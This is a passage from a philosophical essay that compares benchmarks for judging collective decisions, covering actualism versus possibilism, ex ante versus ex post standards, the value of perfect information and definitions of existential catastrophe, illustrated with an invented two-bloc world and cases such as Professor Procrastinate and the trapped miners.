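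A careful AI company can align its own systems but not its competitors', so part of the takeover risk is also a coordination problem. Persuading others is sometimes easy. Forethought suggests that sensible proposals about resources beyond the solar system might meet little resistance for now, because hardly anyone is thinking about them. Earlier decisions, such as who has rights over asteroid mining, could also set precedents for how those resources are governed. These points affect how much one actor can hope to achieve, but whether it should work on survival or on flourishing also depends on many other things.

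### Stakes, responsibility and advice

To know what is at stake, we should use the benchmark for humanity together, which is Ord's idea of what everyone's combined actions could achieve. In the two-bloc world, someone arguing for a treaty between A and B needs the figure of 68, because the treaty is meant to change the conduct that each bloc now treats as given. The figure of 52 is based on B remaining stubborn, so it leaves out what the treaty could gain. But 68 is not a forecast, and neither bloc can use it to decide what to do if the treaty fails.

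To assign responsibility, we need an agent that could have decided otherwise, whether a person or an organised group such as a state. We then hold fixed what the others would have done and ask what this agent could have changed. A is responsible for at most 22 points, and for fewer if it had a good excuse for some of them.

An actor choosing what to do needs its own benchmark, which should include its best predictions of how others will behave and respond to its actions. Whether it should also predict its own later conduct or simply resolve to act well is a separate question.

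Using humanity's benchmark to advise one actor can be disastrous. Suppose an adviser correctly works out that the best policy for the two blocs is to keep their options open and back X, and tells A to do its part. A backs X, B backs Y, and the future is worth 0. Anything else A could have done would have been better. In Lawford-Smith's everyday example, it takes three people to push-start a broken-down car, and your two friends refuse to help because they dislike the driver. It would be good if all three of you pushed, but it doesn't follow that you should push alone.

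Advice meant for everybody does no harm where each contribution helps by itself. If a charity asks the whole world to pay for bed nets against malaria, one person's donation buys some nets even if everyone else ignores the appeal. So before passing on advice meant for everybody, one should work out what happens if only the listener follows it.

Blame goes wrong in a similar way when a critic holds A to the figure of 68, because this charges A with 16 points that only B could have saved. If asked what A should have done instead, the critic can rightly say that it should have kept the options open and backed Y, but that accounts for only 22 of the 38 points. For the other 16, the critic can only say that the blocs should have agreed on X, which A couldn't have done by itself.

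People can also use their individual benchmarks to excuse a bad joint result. When neither pushes, Whiff and Poof can each truthfully say that he did the best he could, yet together they have lost 4 units out of a possible 10. When every actor meets his own benchmark but the group does badly, it is worth checking whether someone could have set up a way of deciding together at an earlier date.

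## Deciding whether to assume that later people choose well

Keeping options open has an expected value of 68 for the two-bloc world only if the blocs later back plan X together. Suppose they could do this, but there is only a 30% chance that they would and a 70% chance that they would quarrel and split, which is worth 0. The expected value of keeping options open is then 0.3 × 68 = 20.4, less than the 30 expected from settling early.

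If we go by what the blocs could have done, the benchmark is 68 and the settled history scores 44%. If we go by what they would have done, settling early was their best choice, so the benchmark is 30 and the same history scores 100%. The date, agent and evidence are the same in both cases, but in the first we assume that the agent will take its later steps well, and in the second we predict how it will take them.

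### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers debate this choice using an example that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review, second best to decline so that the editor can ask someone else, and worst to accept and never write it. The question is whether he should accept, given that he could write the review but would keep putting it off and never write it.

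Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the example to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith and defines the two main answers. According to possibilism, a person ought to do something at a given time if and only if they can do it then and it is part of the best series of acts they can perform from then until they can no longer act. According to actualism, a person ought to do something at a given time if and only if they can do it then and what would happen if they did it is better than what would happen if they did anything else then.

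A possibilist therefore thinks that Procrastinate ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. An actualist thinks that he ought to decline, because someone else would write the review if he declined, and no one would if he accepted. Both can agree that he is able to accept and write the review, since he can accept now and will be able to write it later. They disagree about whether this ability matters to what he should do now, given that he won't use it.

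PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the general pattern. The best option is for a person to do something well, the second best is not to do it and the worst is to do it poorly. If the person did it, they would in fact do it poorly. The two blocs are in the same position, except that they would only probably fail.

The formula for the benchmark is possibilist, because it assumes that the agent carries out the whole policy. An actualist version takes the maximum only over the acts *x* open to the agent at the start:

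B′(a, t, e) = the maximum, over acts x open to *a* at *t*, of Σ P(f | x, e) × v(f)

The probabilities now include a forecast of what the agent will do afterwards. B′ is never higher than B, because the agent's later conduct can at best match the best policy. In the two-bloc world, B is 68 however likely a split is. B′ falls as a split becomes more likely, until the probability of a split reaches about 56%. At that point, keeping options open is worth only 30, the same as settling early.

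### Bad plans and easy excuses

The usual objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. It implies that Procrastinate ought to accept, even though accepting will leave the book without a review. Timmerman and Cohen describe a version with higher stakes, in which the professor is to comment on a student's paper before a job talk and the student will commit suicide if the comments never come. Possibilism still implies that the professor ought to accept, however terrible the consequences.

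Possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman reply by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review. Given that he won't write it, he may also have a conditional obligation to decline. This position is consistent, but possibilists who take it concede a good deal, because the conditional obligation is the one that will keep Procrastinate from doing harm when he answers the editor.

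Critics also point out that a friend who knew Procrastinate well would advise him to decline. Fred Feldman accepts that the friend should give this advice but denies that it is true. Suppose an ornery child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on the child's turning right. We shouldn't tell the child to turn right, though that is what the child ought to do. Feldman seems correct that good advice can be false. But a civilization choosing its own policy has no outside adviser to trick it into the better outcome, so it has to take its own failings into account.

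Actualism has the opposite problem, because it lets people escape obligations through their own vices. On this view, Procrastinate has no duty to help with the review because he wouldn't get round to it. In a grimmer case, a murderer could kill nobody today or tomorrow. But he will in fact kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, and nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. A simple actualist has to say that he ought to kill someone today. The actualist can answer that the ten deaths would be real and that ignoring them would be worse. Still, it is hard to accept that he could have a duty to murder someone because he would otherwise murder more people later.

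Timmerman and Philip Swenson have replied that possibilism also makes some vices too easy to excuse. Apathetic Andy can play video games or read Peter Singer tonight, and either way he can give his spare money to charity tomorrow. Playing games and then giving would be just as good as reading Singer and then giving. But if he plays games, he will spend the money on more games, while if he reads Singer, he will give it away. Possibilism permits him to play games because he *could* still give the money away afterwards. A generation that neglected to build good institutions because its successors could manage without them would be reasoning in the same way.

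Jackson and Pargetter's own view is more complicated than the actualism people usually illustrate with their example. They hold that obligations depend on which options one is comparing. Out of everything Procrastinate could do over the whole period, he ought to accept and write the review, but if the options are just accepting and declining, he ought to decline, because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. They therefore give up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Procrastinate can still meet all his obligations, because if he did accept and write the review, he would have had no obligation to decline.

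On their view, both 68 and 30 can be correct benchmarks for the two blocs, as long as we say which options each one covers. But a planner still has to know which one to use, and comparing too few options can give absurd results. In one example from critics, a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, in descending order of value. If he didn't gamble, he would kill. Suppose we compare only "gamble" and "don't gamble", where "don't gamble" includes both going to work and killing. Then he ought to gamble, even though going to work would be better.

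### What an agent can settle now

Douglas Portmore developed securitism in 2011 as an attempt to keep what is plausible in both views. Under securitism, an act is permissible if it belongs to a permissible course of action that the person can secure now. Roughly, these are the courses that the person would carry out if they formed the right intentions now and held attitudes they have good reason to hold.

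Whether Procrastinate ought to accept the review depends on why he would fail to write it. If he would put it off whatever he resolved today, he can't ensure that it gets written, so he ought to decline. But if he would fail only because he would accept with no intention of writing it, and a sincere decision today would be enough to get it written, he ought to accept and write it. His bad intention doesn't excuse him, because he could drop it at once.

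The blocs may have similar ways to secure their later conduct. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that at stage 1 they could keep their options open and also sign a treaty that sets up a joint way to choose a plan. The treaty would cut the chance of a split from 70% to 20%, raising the value of keeping options open to 0.8 × 68 = 54.4. Someone who compared only "settle early" with "keep options open" would miss this option if the blocs were unlikely to sign without prompting. The benchmark for what they could secure at stage 1 is 54.4, and the settled history scores 55% against it.

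Securitism still allows a person's vices to limit their duties when no decision they make now would overcome those vices. Jacob Ross describes a different difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a woman called Sally. Satanists will kidnap her and corrupt her character. The best she can now secure is that in five years she will kill one person rather than two, although when the time comes she will be able to refrain from killing anyone. On Portmore's version, killing one person is part of a permissible plan today but is impermissible on the day itself. Ross revises the view so that she ought not to kill anyone, as judged from either date.

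A defender of Portmore can reply that Sally can do nothing today to secure that nobody dies, and that we should treat later conduct we can't secure as we treat the conduct of other people. This is sensible when planning. If we expect a later government to misuse a power, we should design the power with that in mind. But planning for the misuse doesn't make it permissible, and a later historian should still judge that government by what it could have done.

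Hybrid views give the two questions separate answers. Timmerman and Cohen distinguish a moral "ought", which concerns the best a person can do over time, from a practical one. Timmerman explains that the practical "ought" allows for the agent's shortcomings, so it can require her to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later. Michael McKinsey's older theory has more levels, with a separate obligation at each. Someone who does only the fourth-best thing has failed to do the third-best, the second-best and the best. In the two-bloc world, backing X together is worth 68, backing Y together 52, settling early and running the institutions well 40, and settling early and running them as expected 30. The actual history was the fourth-best of these courses, and that ranking is more informative than either 44% or 100%.

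Most of this debate assumes there is a fact about what Procrastinate would freely do if he accepted. *Probabilism* develops an answer for people who believe that freedom requires an open future. Someone who doubts there is such a fact can still say how likely Procrastinate is to write the review, and the claim that the blocs have a 70% chance of splitting is of this kind.

Unlike in the Procrastinate case, most of a civilization's later steps are taken by other people. If the agent is the present generation, its descendants' laziness is not its own vice, just as bloc B's stubbornness was not A's, so predicting that laziness excuses no one. If the agent is humanity across all generations, the laziness is one of the agent's own faults. The complaint that actualism excuses vice therefore has much more force against a low benchmark for humanity than against a low benchmark for people alive now.

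### Potential as what the best policy would achieve

Ord's account of potential treats humanity across all generations as the agent. In a note, he considers equating potential with either the best future still possible or the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves discusses the second reading. Ord doesn't commit to either.

On the best-policy reading, the two-bloc world has a potential of 68 at stage 1, although its best possible future is worth 100. The potential is lower because the blocs don't know which plan is right, but their tendency to quarrel doesn't reduce it. After the settlement, potential is 40. If people could run the institutions well at any time but never do, the world keeps this potential but gets only 30. The reading therefore distinguishes losing potential from failing to use it, and Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential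 risks and existential catastrophes* does the same.

Greaves doesn't think this reading is fruitful. Many of the scenarios that people worry about, such as a permanent global dictatorship, are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to follow anything like the best policy in them. If we assume that humanity behaves as well as possible, we exclude such scenarios, which we wanted a definition of existential catastrophe to include.

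The exclusion seems harmless before a dictatorship takes over, because potential is meant to measure what people could achieve, and the danger that they will waste their potential doesn't reduce it. After the takeover, the catastrophe ought to appear as a fall in potential, but whether it does depends on whose best policy we assume.

Ord's potential is what everyone's combined actions could achieve, so it seems we should assume that everyone chooses well, including the dictators. On the day after the takeover, the best policy for all humans is for the dictators to resign and for everyone to rebuild free institutions. If they did so promptly, almost nothing would be lost, so on this reading the takeover hardly reduces humanity's potential. Greaves's objection succeeds here, because we can't define existential catastrophe using an account on which permanent tyranny leaves that potential nearly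 intact.

The result changes if the agent is the people who have lost control. Suppose that a future free of the regime is worth 60, a future under it is worth 5, and the best organised resistance has a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The subjects' best policy is then worth 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.55. If the same people could have expected 50 before the takeover, they have lost 89% of it. The agent must be the same before and after, because if we compared the subjects' 5.55 with what all humans together could have expected earlier, part of the fall would come from leaving the dictators out.

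This answers Greaves if the regime doesn't need its subjects' cooperation, as might be the case with sufficiently advanced technology. But many dictatorships depend on soldiers, clerks and engineers to keep obeying. If all of them refused at once, the regime would fall, so the best policy for the subjects as a group may still be worth nearly 60. Yet if there was hardly any chance that they would all refuse, we would still want to call the takeover a catastrophe. We could narrow the agent again, to those already trying to resist, but then we would be choosing the agent by predicting who will behave well.

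Even this repair does not work for one of Ord's examples of existential catastrophe, a world that forever fails to recognise some key form of harm or injustice. Nobody in such a world needs to have seized control, so there is no excluded group whose options we could use instead. If its people could correct their mistake but never will, the best-policy reading counts their potential as undiminished. That reading can more easily handle Ord's neighbouring example, in which humanity deliberately replaces itself with machines that cannot feel, because the people whose policy we were assuming are no longer there to reverse it. Greaves's objection therefore seems right about failures that remain within everyone's power to correct, but weaker about failures that take this power away.

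Ord also invites readers to think of humanity as a group agent and imagine what it would decide if it were sufficiently rational and wise. Humanity has no procedure for deciding as a group, so Maheshwari suggests in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?* asking what steps it could take to become such an agent. In the two-bloc world, the treaty was one such step.

### Measuring room for improvement and choosing what to do

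To measure how much better things could go, we should assume that later people do the best they can. In the two-bloc world, 47.6 points (68 minus 20.4) depend on how the blocs behave after keeping their options open. Each 10-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a split is worth 6.8 points. An actualist benchmark of 30 gives the settled world a perfect score, which hides the value of making the blocs more cooperative.

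To choose what to do now, we should predict what later people will do. If there is a 70% chance of a split and the blocs can't reduce it, they should settle early, even though they could do far better by keeping their options open and cooperating. The prediction should also include how the blocs' own choices now affect what happens later. If the treaty is available, they should sign it and keep their options open, because doing so is worth 54.4, compared with 30 for settling early.

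People should be more reluctant to predict their own conduct than other people's. Suppose an official expects to run the settled institutions badly but could run them well simply by deciding to. The official can't treat 30 as the most the world could get from those institutions, and should decide to run them well and aim for 40. Someone designing the same institutions a century earlier can't make that decision for the official, and so should plan for an ordinary official.

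Some forecasts deliberately assume conduct that is neither the best possible nor the most likely. *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay, weights the futures humanity could achieve by how likely they would be if nobody made serious, coordinated efforts to promote the best overall outcomes. This is useful for asking how easily a civilization would reach a very good future without aiming at it. But it predicts what will happen only if nobody makes such efforts, and it doesn't measure what people could achieve by making them.

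A plan that relies too heavily on later people choosing well usually gets most of its value from a step that its supporters have no particular reason to expect. "Keep every option open and let a wiser generation decide" may be such a plan. Supporters can test a plan by assuming that later people will act as they probably would, rather than ideally, and seeing whether the plan is still better than the alternatives. If it isn't, they need to find something they can do now to make good choices later more likely.

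When an appraisal excuses too much, worse conduct produces a better score. The table shows what happens to the actualist score of the same settled history, worth 30, as the blocs become more quarrelsome:

| Chance of a split if options stay open | Value of keeping options open | Actualist benchmark | Score of the settled history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68 | 68 | 44% |
| 20% | 54.4 | 54.4 | 55% |
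| 50% | 34 | 34 | 88% |
| 70% | 20.4 | 30 | 100% |

These scores are reasonable if we use them to judge the choice made at stage 1 by people who couldn't influence what the blocs did next. But they are perverse as scores for the blocs, which could raise their score from 44% to 100% just by becoming less willing to cooperate.

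## Judging by what was known at the time or by how things turned out

Suppose the two blocs had kept their options open and backed plan X together, and historians later established that Y was the right plan. The historians could then say that the blocs could have backed Y together at stage 1, and that this would have led to a future worth 100. On the evidence at stage 1, however, backing Y was the worse bet, at 52 against 68.

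The ex ante benchmark is the highest expected value that any policy offers on the evidence the agent had. The ex post benchmark is the value of the best policy given the true state of the world. To write them down, fix the agent and the date, let *s* be a possible state of the world (here, which plan is right), and let v(π, s) be the value of the future if the agent follows policy π in that state. Then

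ex ante benchmark = the maximum, over policies π, of Σ P(s | e) × v(π, s)

ex post benchmark = the maximum, over policies π, of v(π, s), where *s* is the true state

For A and B together at stage 1, the ex ante benchmark is 68. The ex post benchmark is 100 whichever plan is right, because the blocs could have backed either.

The difference of 32 points is what the blocs could expect to gain by finding out which plan is right before they choose. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information, a quantity treated at length by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied statistical decision theory*. In general,

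expected value of perfect information = Σ P(s | e) × [max over π of v(π, s)] − max over π of Σ P(s | e) × v(π, s)

In the first term, the agent learns the state and then picks a policy to suit it. In the second, the agent picks one policy without knowing the state and gets that policy's average value across the states. For the blocs, the difference is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 − 68 = 32. The difference can never be negative, since an agent who learns the state can still pick the policy they would have picked without learning it.

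The lecture notes *The Value of Perfect Information* give the example of a firm that can take a sure $150,000 or choose a venture with a 30% chance of making $300,000, a 50% chance of making $100,000 and a 20% chance of losing $100,000. The venture makes $120,000 on average, so without more information the firm should take the sure sum. If a clairvoyant told the firm the outcome in advance, it would choose the venture only in the best case and would make an average of 0.3 × 300,000 + 0.7 × 150,000 = $195,000. The firm should therefore pay the clairvoyant at most $45,000.

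Hindsight raises the benchmark on average, but it can lower it in a particular case. Suppose there had also been a one in ten chance that a nearby star would explode and kill everyone, whatever the blocs did. The ex ante benchmark would then have been 0.9 × 68 = 61.2. If the star did explode, the ex post benchmark would be 0, and so would the shortfall, because nothing could have helped.

### Scores above 100%

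Suppose the blocs back X and X is right. The future is then worth 100, and dividing this by 68 would give the world 147% of what was achievable, which is impossible because nobody can do better than the best they could have done. The mistake is to divide the value of an outcome known only in hindsight by an average over outcomes that were still uncertain.

The remedy is to use the same evidence for the future being measured and for the benchmark. An outcome goes with the ex post benchmark, and the expected value of what people chose goes with the ex ante one. The last column of the table shows what happens if we divide outcomes by 68 instead:

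| What the blocs did | Right plan | Outcome | Ex post score | Ex ante score | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both backed X | X | 100 | 100% | 100% | 147% |
| Both backed X | Y | 20 | 20% | 100% | 29% |
| Both backed Y | X | 20 | 20% | 76% | 29% |
| Both backed Y | Y | 100 | 100% | 76% | 147% |
| Settled early | either | 30 | 30% | 44% | 44% |

A score of 147% is obviously wrong. A score of 29% is just as wrong but harder to notice, because it looks like an ordinary low score. Blocs that backed X and were unlucky would get it even though they made the best choice open to them. The opposite mixture, which divides the expected value of the best policy by the ex post benchmark, is also misleading. It gives 68%, as though the blocs had lost a third of the value by choosing badly.

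The settled history is worth 30 whichever plan is right, so luck about the plans doesn't affect it, and both 30% and 44% are consistent scores. In hindsight it falls 70 points short. The blocs lost 38 of those points by choosing worse than their evidence supported, and they could have expected to lose the other 32 through ignorance even if they had chosen well.

A mixed comparison can still be useful if we say that it is mixed. "The world did 47% better than it could have expected" is a reasonable way to describe good luck. If the blocs back X, their mixed score will be 147% with a probability of 0.6 and 29% with a probability of 0.4, which averages 100%, so differences from 100% measure only luck. If they choose some other policy, the score combines luck and judgment, and we can't tell from it how much is due to each.

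### Ten miners and three drugs

Philosophers disagree about whether what a person ought to do depends on the facts or on the person's evidence. In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss a case that goes back to Regan. Floodwater is coming, and ten miners are together in one of two shafts. The rescuers don't know which one, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
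|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 live | 0 live |
| Block shaft B | 0 live | 10 live |
| Block neither | 9 live | 9 live |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. The ex ante benchmark is nine lives and the ex post benchmark is ten. Objectivists hold that people ought to do what is best given all the facts, so the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. Subjectivists hold that people ought to do what is best given what they know, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

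The main argument against objectivism is that people can't use it when deciding. G. E. Moore replied that we may be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is probably the best thing to do, even when it turns out not to be. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer that this doesn't help the rescuers, who are certain that blocking neither shaft is not the best option in light of all the facts. Doing what is probably best is also a bad rule in other cases. A driver at a blind intersection on a country road may be nearly sure that no car is coming, so speeding through is probably best in light of all the facts. It would still be wrong to speed, because the driver has to consider how bad a crash would be as well as how likely it is. If the hazard were a mud puddle, the same odds might justify speeding through.

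This seems right, and it is a good reason not to aim at the ex post benchmark. Rescuers who tried to save all ten would have to block a shaft and risk all ten lives.

The main argument against subjectivism concerns advice. An adviser who knows that the miners are in shaft A will tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." But if the rescuers' claim about what they ought to do was only about what their own evidence supported, it was correct and the adviser has nothing to disagree with. A subjectivist might reply that the advice becomes true once the rescuers hear it, because it changes what they know. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this reply fails if the rescuers distrust the adviser, because they then won't learn where the miners are. The subjectivist has to call the advice false, although the adviser has every reason to believe it.

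If "ought" has an objective and a subjective sense, the adviser and the rescuers are talking past each other. Two senses also aren't enough. Suppose the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows, as the rescuers don't, that if both shafts are left open, part of a wall will collapse, sealing off A and flooding B. Blocking A is now the way to save nine for certain, while blocking neither will save all ten or none. The advice "You ought to block A" is then based on neither the rescuers' evidence nor all the facts, so it fits neither sense. Adding a sense for each such case leads to what Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, called an "annoying profusion of oughts".

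Kolodny and MacFarlane keep a single "ought" and give up a rule of logic instead. They deny that one can always infer "we ought to block A" from "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" and "the miners are in A". The debate continues, and *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2025) takes up their observation that words like "ought" depend on a body of information. A benchmark can allow for many bodies of information, because the blank for the evidence can be filled with the rescuers' evidence, the adviser's or all the facts.

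Jackson also gave a medical version of the case. Holly Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011) discusses Michael Zimmerman's retelling, in which a doctor, Jill, treats a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug B is certain to cure him partially, which is worth 40. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely, worth 50, and the other would kill him, worth −100. Jill can't tell which is the cure and gives each a 50% chance, so the expected value of giving either is −25. The cure is in fact A. The ex ante benchmark is therefore 40, the ex post benchmark is 50, and perfect information would be worth 10.

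Zimmerman uses the case to argue that the evidence-relative "ought" is the only one that matters morally. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong. A conscientious Jill would give drug B, even though she knows that some other drug would be better. So giving B can't be wrong, and objectivism must be false because it implies that giving B is wrong.

Smith has two objections. The first is that Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to *risk* doing wrong. If Jill's evidence made it 99.998% likely that objectivism is true, and so that giving B is wrong, giving B would still be wise. It is hard to see why a conscientious person could accept a 99.998% chance of doing wrong but not a 100% chance.

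The second, more serious objection is that the same argument can be used against Zimmerman's own view. Harry, another doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose between two treatments. He can't estimate any probabilities, but he knows that without treatment the patient could at worst lose the use of a foot, while with either treatment the patient could lose the use of a hand, which is far worse. A reliable colleague tells him only that leaving the tremor untreated doesn't have the highest expected value. Smith thinks that a conscientious Harry would leave it untreated anyway. If so, Zimmerman's reasoning would also imply that maximizing expected value isn't what people ought to do. Smith concludes that the argument proves too much, since for any standard one can find someone who lacks the information to apply it.

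Harry's case also shows that the ex ante benchmark can be hard to work out. His colleague may know that one treatment has a higher expected value, but Harry can't tell which one. So we should be careful about saying that people fell short on the evidence they had when only an expert could have seen what that evidence supported.

Objectivists have a good answer to the complaint that they blame people for bad luck. In a case from Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez find her wallet. Chen has no way of knowing that someone has wired the switch to a bomb, and the explosion kills twenty people. An objectivist says that Chen acted wrongly but is not to blame. In the same way, someone who takes your jacket after unavoidably mistaking it for their own identical one violates your rights but is not to blame. Chen would even have deserved blame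 for *not* flipping the switch, since she had every reason to think that flipping it would only help.

Graham argues that conscientious people who ask what it would be wrong to do are all asking the same question, and that the two sides answer it differently rather than just meaning different things by "wrong". Graham may be right about wrongness, but we can use a benchmark without settling that dispute, because both sides can agree that the rescuers could expect to save at most nine miners and that ten could have lived.

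We should use the ex ante benchmark to assess the quality of a decision. Objectivists can accept this, because they also judge blame by what the person had reason to believe. We need the ex post benchmark to find out how much better history could have gone, or how much was lost through ignorance. A critic who confuses the two will blame the blocs for not backing Y. We can test that criticism by asking what evidence favoured Y at stage 1. If the critic can only cite later events, the blocs may have made no mistake. The opposite mistake is to conclude from an ex ante score of 100% that nothing was lost. If the blocs backed X and Y was right, they missed a future worth 80 points more, even though they chose well.

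### Helping someone across the road

Definitions of existential catastrophe also have to use either foresight or hindsight. Greaves begins with a hindsight (ex post) definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. On this definition, people living through an event can never be sure that it is an existential catastrophe. If a dictatorship takes over the world and has a 1% chance of falling, there is about a 99% chance that the takeover is one. People can still estimate the risk in advance, and preventing such a takeover would reduce existential risk.

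But small acts can also have enormous consequences. Suppose you help someone across the road. This slightly affects who is born afterwards, and those changes lead to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. On the ex post definition, your help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this is arguably a little strange. It seems more natural to say that a harmless act happened to cause a later catastrophe.

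The verdict may still be harmless. It doesn't imply that anyone should have spent a fortune to stop you from helping, because nobody could have foreseen the connection. For all anyone knew, *not* helping could equally have led to disaster.

We could avoid the verdict by counting only losses that are part of the event itself. We call the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami a catastrophe partly because the deaths it caused were part of it, whereas nothing bad happened at the roadside. Greaves rejects this because it would also exclude the central examples, human extinction and permanent dictatorship, which are existential catastrophes mainly because of their effects on all the centuries that follow.

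Alternatively, an event could count as "bringing about" a loss only if the chain of causes is predictable, or would still have led to the loss under slightly different circumstances. This handles the road example correctly, but it also makes the definition depend on what people could have foreseen. Greaves suggests that it may then be more natural to define existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value, which is an ex ante definition.

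Unpredictable consequences are more of a problem for the ex post benchmark. With unlimited hindsight, the best policy open to the blocs at stage 1 might be an odd series of small acts, such as missing trains and prolonging handshakes, that would have led by chance to the birth of unusually wise leaders. Some such series probably exists for almost any civilization at almost any date. The ex post benchmark would then be close to the best physically possible future for everyone, and we could learn very little from it about anyone's choices.

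The figure of 100 avoids this because hindsight in the two-bloc example adds only one fact, which plan was right. For a real history, we have to say which facts we are adding, for instance "judged on the evidence at stage 1 and on which plan later proved right". Like Greaves's repair, this moves partway back towards an ex ante standard, since everything else stays as uncertain as it was.

### Distance from the best outcome or from the best bet

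The risk theorist Martin Peterson faced the same choice in defining catastrophes of any size. According to Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk*, Peterson's simplest definition counts an outcome as a catastrophe if its utility (how desirable it is) is at or below a threshold. His more complex definitions instead use the outcome's distance from either the highest utility possible in the choice situation or the highest expected utility of any available option.

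Suppose we call an outcome in the two-bloc world a catastrophe if it is at least 50 points below the reference value. The settled future, worth 30, is a catastrophe if the reference value is the highest possible utility, which is 70 points higher, but not if we use the highest expected utility, which is 38 points higher.

The definition based on expected utility compares an outcome with an expectation, the same mixture that produced the 147%. The mixture does no harm here because the comparison is explicit and serves only to determine whether an outcome is very bad. But the distance between the outcome and the expectation doesn't by itself show that someone chose badly.

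The highest utility possible in a choice situation can also differ from the ex post benchmark. If you could have bought any of a thousand lottery tickets and all of them lost, the highest utility possible when you chose was the jackpot, but the best you could in fact have done was keep your money. Measured against the jackpot, you fell far short, even though no ticket would have won it.

People can agree that an outcome would be a catastrophe and still disagree about how to act on the risk of it. Someone who maximizes expected utility gives no special weight to whether an outcome crosses the threshold for catastrophe. In *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, Peterson (2002) shows that no rule that does give it special weight can meet all of a set of attractive requirements, and argues for giving up rigid rules such as always choosing the option with the least bad worst case.

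### Ignorance that research could have cured

So far the blocs have had no way to find out which plan is right, so the 32 points they could expect to lose through ignorance were nobody's fault. If they could have investigated, they could have avoided some of that loss.

To extend the invented example, suppose the blocs can commission a study at stage 1 to find out which plan is right. They then back whichever plan the study supports. The study's reliability is the chance that its result is correct, and this chance is the same whichever plan is right.

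| Reliability of the study | Expected value of following it | Gain over 68 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68 | 0 |
| 75% | 80 | 12 |
| 90% | 92 | 24 |
| 100% | 100 | 32 |

A study that is right 60% of the time adds no value, because the blocs can already be right that often by backing X. More accurate studies add more, up to the 32 points that perfect information would add. If the delay and expense of the study that is right 90% of the time reduce the outcome's value by the equivalent of 5 points, the best policy is to commission it and follow its report, for an expected value of 87.

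The ex ante benchmark therefore rises from 68 to 87, and the settled history's score falls from 44% to 34%. This doesn't require hindsight, because although the blocs don't know at stage 1 what the study will report, they know they can commission it and act on the result, and a policy can include both steps. Similarly, if Jill could order a quick test to tell the cure from the poison, testing first would be one of her options, and giving drug B straight away might no longer be the best one.

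The benchmark should credit inquiry only with what people could have expected to gain from it. Suppose a forgotten report in one of a million archive boxes shows that Y is right. The blocs could have opened that box, but they had no reason to choose it over the others. On their evidence, opening boxes at random was worth almost nothing, however valuable that one box turned out to be. The benchmark also doesn't rise if the study would take ten years and the blocs have to choose within one. To fault them for not starting the study sooner, we would have to set the benchmark from an earlier date.

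Waiting can also be an option, and Stefánsson discusses postponing a decision until better evidence arrives. One could regard postponement as one of the alternatives, or as a choice not to list the alternatives yet. If the drawbacks of waiting are too great, one can choose something flexible enough to change when the evidence comes in. A benchmark that starts before the postponement has to include both waiting and choosing something flexible. Otherwise, a hasty decision would get the highest rating for making the best use of the evidence available, even though that evidence would soon have improved.

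People may also fail to think of a possibility. Stefánsson finds it meaningless to ask how someone should respond to a potential catastrophe that she is unaware of and doesn't suspect she might be missing. We can still ask whether she was rationally permitted to be unaware of it. A civilization that never considered some danger may have had no reason to, or it may have ignored people who were trying to describe the danger.

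People can score well on the ex ante benchmark by staying ignorant. Suppose the blocs turn down the 90% study because they don't want to hear that X is wrong, and then back X together. Judged from just after the refusal, they score 100%, because backing X, worth 68, was the best policy still open to them. Judged from just before it, they score only 78%, because they could have expected 87 with the study. So when decision-makers say they acted reasonably on the evidence they had, we should also ask why they didn't have more.

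## Defining existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe is the event that such a risk threatens. The second half of the definition covers cases in which people survive but lose nearly all of their future's potential value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and rules for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the catastrophe, even though the takeover had already destroyed most of that value.

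They then change the example so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If we don't count this takeover as an existential catastrophe, we leave out the kind of event we wanted to avoid. If we do count it, and humanity later escapes, we have called a loss permanent when it wasn't.

Bostrom has a partial answer. He calls an advanced civilization "irremediably" flawed when nobody could feasibly fix it later, and a slight chance of fixing it may not count as feasible. But then we have to decide how small a chance is too small to count, and two almost identical takeovers can fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

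Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

### A dictatorship with an escape hatch

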